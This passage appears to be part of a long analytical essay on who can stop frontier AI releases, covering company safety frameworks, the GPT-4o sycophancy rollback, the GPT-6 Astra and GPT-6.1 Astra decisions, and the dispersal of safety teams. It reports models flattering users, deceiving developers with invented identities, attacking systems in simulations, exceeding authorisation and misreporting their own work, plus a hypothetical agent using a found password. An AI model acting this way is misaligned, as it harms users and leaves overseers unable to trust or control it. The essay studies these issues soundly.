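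Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with companies using the extra time to build controls that prevent accidents. Someone with access to a developer's records could verify much of this by comparing the old schedule with the new one and checking which jobs ran on a model during its 14 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access to outside evaluators who work inside the company. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have so far given less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

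## Who can stop a release

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for, what safeguards they require and who decides whether to release a model. In most of these frameworks, safety staff run the tests and give advice, and an executive then makes the final decision.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it rates a model "High" if the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

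Before a launch, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has reached one of the levels or ask for slower, more thorough work, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts.

If the model has reached a level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could happen, what the company will do to prevent it and how well those measures work. The group can then recommend the launch, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes. It aims to make its suggestions as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

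The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, so leadership could remove someone who objected too often by not reappointing them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, which suggests that the group's recommendation could omit a warning that several members wanted to include. An April 2025 article, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, pointed out that the framework does not name the members. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of them also build or sell the models they review.

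The group still has some leverage. OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore leaves a record that colleagues can ask about. Staff pressure can matter at OpenAI, where employees once rebelled and got a dismissed chief executive back.

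In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller harms than the first, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it unless added measures reduce the risk enough.

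This rule can't stop a launch by itself, because someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The document refers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs a deployment, and under that framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the judgement.

### The other five companies

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive shares the final judgement on risk with the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows the company to release a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability only after a corporate governance body has approved its safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

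Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, leaves the release decision to a leadership team, which can approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Microsoft's framework from the same year gives the decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, after they receive a written recommendation. xAI's 2025 risk framework assigns responsibility for particular risks to named "risk owners", but is much vaguer about who makes the final decision on a launch.

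| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who could reverse it | Can safety staff block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff, sometimes outside evaluators | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | No |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, other staff, outside groups | Safety and research staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Unclear if the two disagree |
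| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, sometimes outside evaluators | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Google's top executives | Only through that body |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| Microsoft | Model developers and reviewers | AI governance staff | Executive officers or delegates | Chief executive and board | No |
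| xAI | Internal staff | Risk owners | Not clearly stated | Elon Musk | No published right |

OpenAI's board has written authority to reverse a launch. For the other companies, the table lists who could overrule a launch decision through ordinary control of the business. The last four rows are based on documents from 2025, and the companies may have changed their procedures since.

Companies have a good reason not to give safety staff a veto. A reviewer who loses little from a delay tends to test for too long, as in the earlier invented example, and a veto would let that reviewer impose the delay on everyone. But under the usual arrangement, an executive who stands to lose from a delay can always overrule a reviewer who is worried about harm.

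Anthropic's arrangement, in which two people share the release decision, could come closest to a veto. If both have to approve a launch, either can stop it. If they only have to reach a judgement together, the more senior one will probably prevail. The difference matters only if they disagree, and there is no public record of them doing so.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, contained the best-known promise to pause. The company defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level required. If a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place, Anthropic would pause training until they were, regardless of what competitors were doing.

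The February 2026 revision removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. TIME reported that Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders both consider the company to be ahead in the AI race and believe there is a significant risk of catastrophe. The company also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors carried on.

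That argument has some force. If a careful company stops and careless ones don't, the careless ones train the most capable models, and the careful one has less money and influence to do anything about it. A company may also be tempted to interpret its own test results leniently if a bad result would mean an open-ended halt. A promise its leaders expect to keep may be better than a stricter one they would try to get around.

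Under the new condition, if three companies are within a few weeks of each other, each can reasonably say that it isn't clearly ahead. None then has to delay, even if all three think a catastrophe is a real possibility. Anthropic's leaders also judge for themselves whether both parts of the condition are met. Before February, a worried employee could point to a missing safeguard and to a sentence that said what the company then had to do. Now the employee also has to persuade the leaders that the company is clearly ahead.

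OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors, but it covers safeguards rather than pauses. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the situation, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than matching a rival, but safeguards could still end up weak if several companies in turn lowered theirs to just above a competitor's.

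Anthropic has since been more cautious than its weaker promise might suggest. Dario Amodei estimated that it was several months ahead when it held Mythos back, so at least the first part of the condition may have been true. No rule seems to have forced it to put off pretraining its next model in November. These delays are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders are willing to do, but weaker evidence of what the policy would make different leaders do, or the same leaders if the company lost its lead.

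### The test in India

An approval requirement can't stop a release if people deploy the model without getting approval. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint deployment safety board, which was meant to review important releases of OpenAI's technology. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had approved it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described Microsoft's tests in India to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's model. It then confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

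OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman told them in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. The directors heard about the India test from an employee, not from Altman. These accounts come largely from people who later opposed Altman in the fight over his dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety.

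The joint board's purpose was to examine the model before users had access to it, even in a small trial like the India test. Such trials are a sensible way to learn about a new system, and nobody is known to have been harmed in this one. But the board's members had formal authority to approve a release and no practical way of noticing that one had begun. A company can partly fix this with software that blocks users' access to a new model until someone has recorded an approval. Executives could still overrule the reviewers, but they couldn't forget to consult them, and directors would know where to find the approval record.

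### A model that felt "off"

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after putting it through the company's normal checks. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them, agreed with nearly anything and encouraged some plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in a post in early May that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly "off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the favourable results. The company launched the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

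OpenAI traced part of the fault to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and the new signal had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The trial with users had much the same weakness, because if flattery makes people rate a model more highly, their ratings won't reveal the flattery. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, and here user approval was the part of the work that was easy to measure.

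The Preparedness Framework would probably not have helped to stop the update. OpenAI had published a new version on 15 April, ten days earlier, which covers small updates to a model only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A change in personality isn't such an increase. The new version also dropped persuasion, perhaps the nearest category to sycophancy. OpenAI said that the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that its other policies dealt with it. Most launches don't come near a catastrophic threshold, so an employee who wants to stop a launch usually needs to cite another rule.

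After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and user trials looked good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

This changed what counts as evidence more than who decides. A tester's hunch could now be a possible reason to stop a release, even without a number to support it. But the person weighing it against a successful user trial could still be someone who wanted to launch. With enough testers, one of them will also find something odd about almost any model, and a company that stopped each time would release very little.

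### When a model reached the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI found signs that GPT-6 Astra might be its first model with Critical cyber capabilities. In that case, its framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability.

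OpenAI halted much of the work that summer, but some jobs involving Astra continued under stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of the model on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI gave fairly detailed evidence for the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, gave a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitoring that stops a task if the model seems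 to be doing something unauthorised, and initially restricted the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

OpenAI may well have satisfied the rule in substance, but outsiders can't confirm it because the rule requires a Critical standard and the public framework doesn't contain one. OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover the new safeguards, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest public one. The company therefore seems to have worked out what a Critical model needed at about the same time as it judged that Astra had it. Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody had built such a model before, but a standard written before the product was finished would have been easier to trust.

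An outside test later gave a less favourable picture of the model. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. The model had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team, still found them concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

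### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day as that report, OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was finished, and the company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. According to reporter.gr, a Greek news site that relayed the Journal's report, the new model wrote better than earlier ones and was better at finishing demanding tasks without help.

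The model that OpenAI held off on releasing did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went beyond what they had authorised, carrying on without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

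Exceeding instructions and reporting poorly each make the other more serious. If an agent deletes the wrong files and reports it, the user can restore them from a backup. A muddled report of work done exactly as asked may annoy the user, but nothing is lost. An agent that exceeds its instructions and leaves this out of its report can do damage that nobody looks for.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task meets friction. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, but the agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. A lazy agent reports that the repair is impossible, while an overeager one uses a colleague's password that it found in an old message. The user wants something in between, such as an agent that does everything it can without the file and then asks for access. Training that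 rewards finished repairs will tend to favour the overeager agent unless it also penalises unauthorised access.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, so OpenAI had probably gone too far along this trade-off in fixing a real complaint. Nothing in the reports suggests the model had crossed a new threshold of dangerous ability. The reports give no scores, and OpenAI does not appear to have said what the standard was or how far short of it the model fell.

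### Cancelled, delayed or restricted

News outlets described the decision differently. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the launch, while Jackson wrote that the company was scrapping it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. In November, OpenAI wrote of "holding back" models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

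OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no new date. According to Jackson, it kept the underlying base model and said it would use it for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. Describing Astra as "delayed" is therefore misleading, although the word fairly describes the base model and the work that had gone into it. According to reporter.gr, the company would instead concentrate on making future, more capable models safer.

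There is no sign that GPT-6.1 Astra later became available to a limited group. That idea probably comes from confusion with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which did start that way. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that selected organisations would get GPT-6 Astra first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days.

The announcement came on a Monday, at an awkward time for OpenAI. The next day, Altman was due to open the company's annual developer conference, where it had shown off new models in the past, and Greg Brockman was expected at the White House for a meeting between President Trump and AI executives. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and got into government websites. Some users responded to the news about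 6.1 by promising to switch to Anthropic.

The conference may have affected when OpenAI made the announcement without being the reason for the decision. A cynic could say that the announcement suited a company that was about to face politicians and wanted to look responsible. Jackson expected people to claim it was meant to stir up interest among investors and the public, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Giving up a launch just before the conference also seems a large sacrifice to make for attention.

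### Who made the decision

OpenAI has not said publicly who made the final decision. Jain explained the decision, and NPR reported that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns behind it, but neither fact shows who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated would have decided. The company has also not said whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. In its November account of its procedures, OpenAI says that each stage of development requires a safety review, and that the resulting judgements "may be reviewed" with the group.

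The framework may not have required OpenAI to stop. A model with dangerous cyber capabilities needs safeguards against harmful actions it might take on its own, but OpenAI allows itself several ways to show that those safeguards are in place. One is evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, which would have been hard to produce for GPT-6.1 Astra. Another is oversight that catches and stops harmful actions, and OpenAI already had such monitoring in place for GPT-6 Astra. An executive determined to launch could have argued that the monitoring was enough.

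The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promises better. After the sycophancy episode, the company had said that deception and unreliability could block a launch even if users liked the model, and GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work. It is unclear whether anyone cited that rule. Still, OpenAI released a flattering model in 2025 over its testers' doubts, and seventeen months later it held back a more capable one. Better tests probably explain some of the difference, since the safety staff had measurements in 2026, while the 2025 testers had only an impression.

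### When the leadership agrees

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision may be a sign that safety staff at OpenAI have gained power, as is often assumed. But outsiders can't tell from a stopped release alone whether safety staff could have forced the stop or could only ask for it.

An outsider who reads that a company stopped a launch over safety objections cannot tell whether its safety staff can veto releases or only advise against them. Suppose the staff object to four launches and the chief executive agrees with three of the objections. The company stops all four launches if the staff have a veto, but only three if they can only advise. The fourth launch would show which power the staff have, but if they can only advise, the company releases the model as usual and has little reason to mention that anyone objected.

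There was little sign of disagreement at OpenAI in September 2026. Altman had joined calls for the whole industry to slow down, and the company had just halted some of its own training. There were also commercial reasons to hold the model back, and a product manager who cared only about sales might have made the same decision as Jain. A business that gives an agent access to its files will be unhappy if the agent exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of what it did. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new model to offer, and it could reuse the same base model.

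The safety staff could still have had a lot of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. If Altman accepted the staff's judgement of the test results, they effectively made the decision, even though the framework gives them no right to. Such influence can work well for years, but it lasts only as long as the chief executive listens.

The release of GPT-6 Astra at the start of the same month, despite the inconclusive tests that 80,000 Hours described, comes closer to a case of disagreement. The two decisions are compatible because the evidence differed. The safety staff had found that 6.1 was worse than the model already on sale, whereas the testers of GPT-6 Astra couldn't reach a conclusion and OpenAI had its own results showing an improvement. If this is how the company treats evidence, its safety staff can stop a model that they can show to be worse, but will find it much harder to stop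 one because they can't show that it is safe.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but worries that the decision was left to OpenAI. A company has strong financial reasons to keep its best model on the market, and even if OpenAI behaves sensibly, a competitor may take advantage of the gap. A reader replied under the article that only the company that made the model could decide not to release it. This is true when a company chooses not to sell a model, since no outsider needs to approve that choice, but it is less convincing when a company wants to sell a model that its own safety staff think is dangerous.

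OpenAI already promises to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It could show how much authority the group has by publishing the group's recommendation alongside each launch decision, even a year late and with the sensitive parts removed. Outsiders could then count how often leadership went ahead against the group's advice. A count of zero over many launches would be ambiguous, because executives might always have listened or the group might have learned not to object. A single case in which the group said no, the chief executive wanted to launch and the model stayed unreleased would be much stronger evidence of the group's authority. No frontier developer has yet published such a case.

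## Where the safety team sits in the organisation

A tester who is worried about a model usually tells their own manager first. That manager may run a safety department, a product or a research group. The tester's place in the organisation affects what they work on, how early they hear about a new model, and how giving a warning changes their chances of promotion.

### Three managers for the same tester

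Suppose Tern hires another tester for its hospital assistant. If the tester joins a separate safety unit, the head of that unit sets the tester's priorities and writes the annual review. Finding a serious fault counts as good work, even if it delays a launch. But the unit doesn't take part in the daily discussions where engineers change the training plan, and it may not see a model until it is nearly finished. Engineers who meet the testers only when a launch is at risk have little reason to volunteer information. The unit can become so isolated that it writes careful reports about problems the engineers could have fixed easily three months earlier.

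If the tester joins the team that makes the assistant, the product manager sets the tester's priorities and writes their performance review. The tester hears about hospitals' complaints within days, knows the real launch date and can get a filter changed without a meeting between departments. But the product manager, who decides on the tester's promotion, also has a revenue target. A similar conflict over reporting lines arose at Boeing. Even if the manager never suppresses a report, the tester learns over a year or two which findings are welcome, and spends more time on faults that annoy hospitals and less on those that would mostly hurt strangers.

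The third possibility is to put the safety team in research, where the head of research sets priorities and a research manager writes the tester's review. The tester learns about a new training method before anyone uses it, and can help to change the model itself instead of adding a filter afterwards. But the tester may be drawn into capability work. People who are good at finding a model's faults are often good at improving its performance too, and their colleagues will ask for help whenever a training run goes wrong. If a safety researcher spends three weeks helping to get each model ready for sale, and launches come seven weeks apart, as Anthropic's did this autumn, that work takes 43 per cent of the researcher's time, though the company can still count the researcher as full-time safety staff.

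A company can also mix these arrangements by having the tester work alongside the researchers while the safety chief writes the tester's performance review. The tester then gets information early, and their pay doesn't depend on a launch. However, two managers now compete for the tester's time, and the researchers may be more guarded with a colleague who reports to someone else, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

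### OpenAI's argument for integration

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". A safety team that only studies imagined future models may spend years on the wrong problem. Working closely with the people training models lets the team try an idea on a real system and try another if it fails.

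Goldman (2024) points out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from researchers whose main concern was future models. Contact with real models presumably helped them, but their success also suggests that a company can benefit from letting some researchers work on problems its products don't have yet.

Several safety experts outside the dispute told The Information in 2024 that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The same article also gave reasons to doubt the new structure, which seemed to put more power directly under Altman. The company's new Safety and Security Committee consisted of Altman and three other board members.

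OpenAI made a similar argument in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research. Mark Chen, the head of research, told staff in a memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Chen said in a statement that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*).

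The new arrangement probably gives safety staff earlier information, but it also puts their leader further from the chief executive. Under the 2025 plan, Johannes Heidecke would have reported directly to Altman. Heidecke's replacement, Saachi Jain, reports to Glaese, who presumably reports to Chen. If the 2025 plan took effect, warnings that once went straight to Altman now pass through two other people first. Both are also responsible for research, so they would understand the warnings well but have their own reasons to want the model finished.

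OpenAI had good reason to want better coordination. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders handling the first security response in July. The signs appeared before the July reorganisation, so they can't be evidence against it. But putting everyone under one vice-president might not have helped unless the people who saw the signs knew whom to tell and what that person had to do. OpenAI says it has since been writing clearer rules for this.

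The best evidence so far for the integrated arrangement is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reorganisation, after safety staff under Glaese had measured the model's faults. Moving into research had evidently not stopped the safety staff from finding problems or being heard. But executives had few reasons to resist holding the model back, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under the same arrangement despite its testers' inconclusive results.

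### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team came closest to a separate safety unit, although it depended on the general computing budget. When OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the company moved its work into the broader research effort, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The alignment lead that summer was a senior figure, co-founder John Schulman, but he left for Anthropic in August, as the newsletter Obsolete later recounted.

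Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company who left in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August. His figures cover more than the Superalignment team. In the quoted part of its reply, OpenAI praised its safety record but did not dispute the numbers.

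Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. He also said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. So the research continued after the closure, but OpenAI lost much of the group that knew how to do it.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it, and the world, were prepared for much more powerful AI. In October 2024 the team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that the team would close. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. The team's economic research went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going, according to Fortune (2024). A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that the mission would be easier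 to pursue from outside.

When OpenAI closed the team, it lost a group whose job included giving executives unwelcome advice about the company as a whole. Product teams and training groups have little use for such advice, so a company can easily stop getting it when the staff are split among other teams. The closure did not remove any tests from OpenAI's launches, because testing was not the team's main job.

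News outlets give different accounts of what the Mission Alignment team did. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team of seven, created in 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, writes that it focused on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

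Platformer's description of the Mission Alignment team is probably more accurate than Ropek's, which fits OpenAI's technical alignment research. That research continued under Glaese after the team closed in early 2026. If so, the team was a small group that reminded people what the company was for, and it did not include the researchers who train models to behave well. OpenAI moved all seven members to other teams. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then left in July, after nine years of safety research at the company.

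In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI flatly denied this. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side seems to dispute that senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

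Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The change is defensible because experts in biology and hacking have little to teach each other about testing. But some risks span more than one specialism. An AI system that improves itself may also become better at breaking out of a test environment, and a specialist in either subject might see only part of the problem. Constantin notes that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. Jain presumably does, as does the Safety Advisory Group when it reviews a launch, but both have a lot of other material to read.

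The team's leadership had also been unstable. Dylan Scandinaro had run it only since February, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). Six months is barely enough time to hire good testers and learn which executives will listen, so the team might have had little influence even if it had kept its name and budget.

### When the harm helps to sell the product

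OpenAI's Model Behavior team shows why a company might want safety-related staff close to training. The team of about 14 researchers shaped how the company's models interact with people. In August 2025, OpenAI moved it into the larger Post Training group, TechCrunch reported. A training signal had helped make GPT-4o flatter its users that April, so it made sense to put the people who understood the model's personality next to those who chose the training signals.

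The move also made the head of Post Training responsible for both a model's personality and its general improvement. If users prefer a flattering model, that person must now weigh users' ratings against the objections of a much smaller group. An experienced manager may do this well, but the small group no longer has a leader of its own to escalate disagreements.

A related problem arose with ChatGPT users who became attached to the chatbot. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, moved to Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting those users' mental health, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Vallone did not comment. Attachment can harm users but also keep them paying, so a product manager may see success in a conversation that a safety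 researcher considers harmful. Moving the researcher to another department wouldn't remove this disagreement, but it could change who resolves it.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft dispersed most of its ethics and society team before closing it. The team helped product designers anticipate how AI could hurt people, and had about 30 members at its largest in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others to other parts of the company. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told them that more of the work would now happen inside product teams. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, according to Platformer.

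Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in that office and in its product teams. Former members of the closed team said that product staff often didn't know how to apply the office's principles and had needed someone to show them. Both accounts could be right, since more people may have had responsibility for ethics while fewer had time to explain to a designer how a principle applied to a particular feature.

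Between the two cuts, in February 2023, Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot to early users. The chatbot threatened some of them and told a journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges. This is weak evidence against the dispersed arrangement, because nobody knows whether the full team would have examined the chatbot or noticed the problem, which appeared mostly in long conversations.

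Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members went to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the former members would continue to support this work across the company. It did not publish how much time their new managers would allow for this, which matters when someone moves from checking products to building them.

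Jimmy Ba led safety at xAI and also did research important to the development of its AI model, Grok, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026). Someone in that position knows the model well but has to check work they helped to create. Ba left in February 2026, apparently on friendly terms. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, stayed on as an adviser.

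Former xAI employees gave a much harsher account of safety at the company in interviews with The Verge, relayed in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Elon Musk had deliberately made the model less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship. Musk attributed some of that winter's departures to a restructuring meant to speed up execution.

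The former employees spoke anonymously, and "zero" is probably an exaggeration, because the company had published a risk framework. In June, a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued, alleging that the company had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His claim is unproven, but a court can test it. If these accounts are accurate, where xAI's safety staff sat in the organisation hardly mattered, because the person at the top did not want their work.

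Sam Altman told The New Yorker that safety researchers had left OpenAI because his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

### How much a closure tells an outsider

AI companies reorganise often and sometimes close safety teams without cutting safety work, so a closure is only weak evidence of cuts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is cutting safety work. If 60 per cent of companies making such cuts close a named safety team, and 40 per cent of other companies do too, news of a closure should raise the outsider's estimate to 60 per cent.

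The outsider then learns that half of the team's members had stopped doing safety work within a year. If that happens at 50 per cent of companies that cut back and 10 per cent of the others, the estimated probability that this company cut back rises to 88 per cent, treating the closure and the headcount as independent evidence. The headcount changes the estimate much more than the closure did, but companies rarely publish it.

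| Team | Size | What happened to the staff | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI, 2024 | About 25 | Some left; others joined research teams | Research, with a co-founder as alignment lead until August |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI, 2024 | Not public | Some moved to economic research; the rest unclear | Chief economist, for part of it |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI, 2026 | 7 | All transferred | Unclear |
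| Preparedness, OpenAI, 2026 (closure disputed) | Not public | Apparently no job losses | Senior staff under the head of safety |
| Ethics and society, Microsoft, 2023 | About 30, later 7 | Most transferred; the last group laid off | Product teams and a central office |
| Responsible AI, Meta, 2023 | Not public | Most moved to generative AI products | Product and infrastructure managers |

Counting job titles can overstate how much safety work a company does. Suppose a company moves a 20-person safety team into research. A year later, 18 still have safety titles, but each spends 43 per cent of their time improving models for launch. The company can say it kept 90 per cent of its safety staff, although they do only as much safety work as about ten full-time people.

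It also helps to know which projects survived and who could cancel them. Kokotajlo's former colleagues had permission to continue similar research, but a project that needs a research manager's permission every few months is easier to cancel than one that belongs to a team set up to do it. Projects with no likely use in the next product are the most informative cases, since a company would probably keep the others anyway.

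The rank of the new manager matters because someone has to defend the team's work when chips or staff are short. Moving a team from a middle manager to a vice-president could strengthen it even if it loses its name. Schulman's short time as alignment lead shows that rank alone isn't enough. An outsider would also want to know how long the new manager stays and whether the manager's performance review depends on safety results.

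Departures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The leaders of both Superalignment and AGI Readiness left around the time their teams closed, so some staff may have left to follow a leader they trusted rather than because of the reorganisation. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source described the wave of executive exits that summer as an overdue removal of weak leaders. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn after writing the safety reports for 12 launches, blamed the culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A researcher in any of the three positions would face that rush, but one whose manager is responsible for the launch date would find it hardest to ask for more time.

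## What accident investigations found at NASA, Boeing and BP

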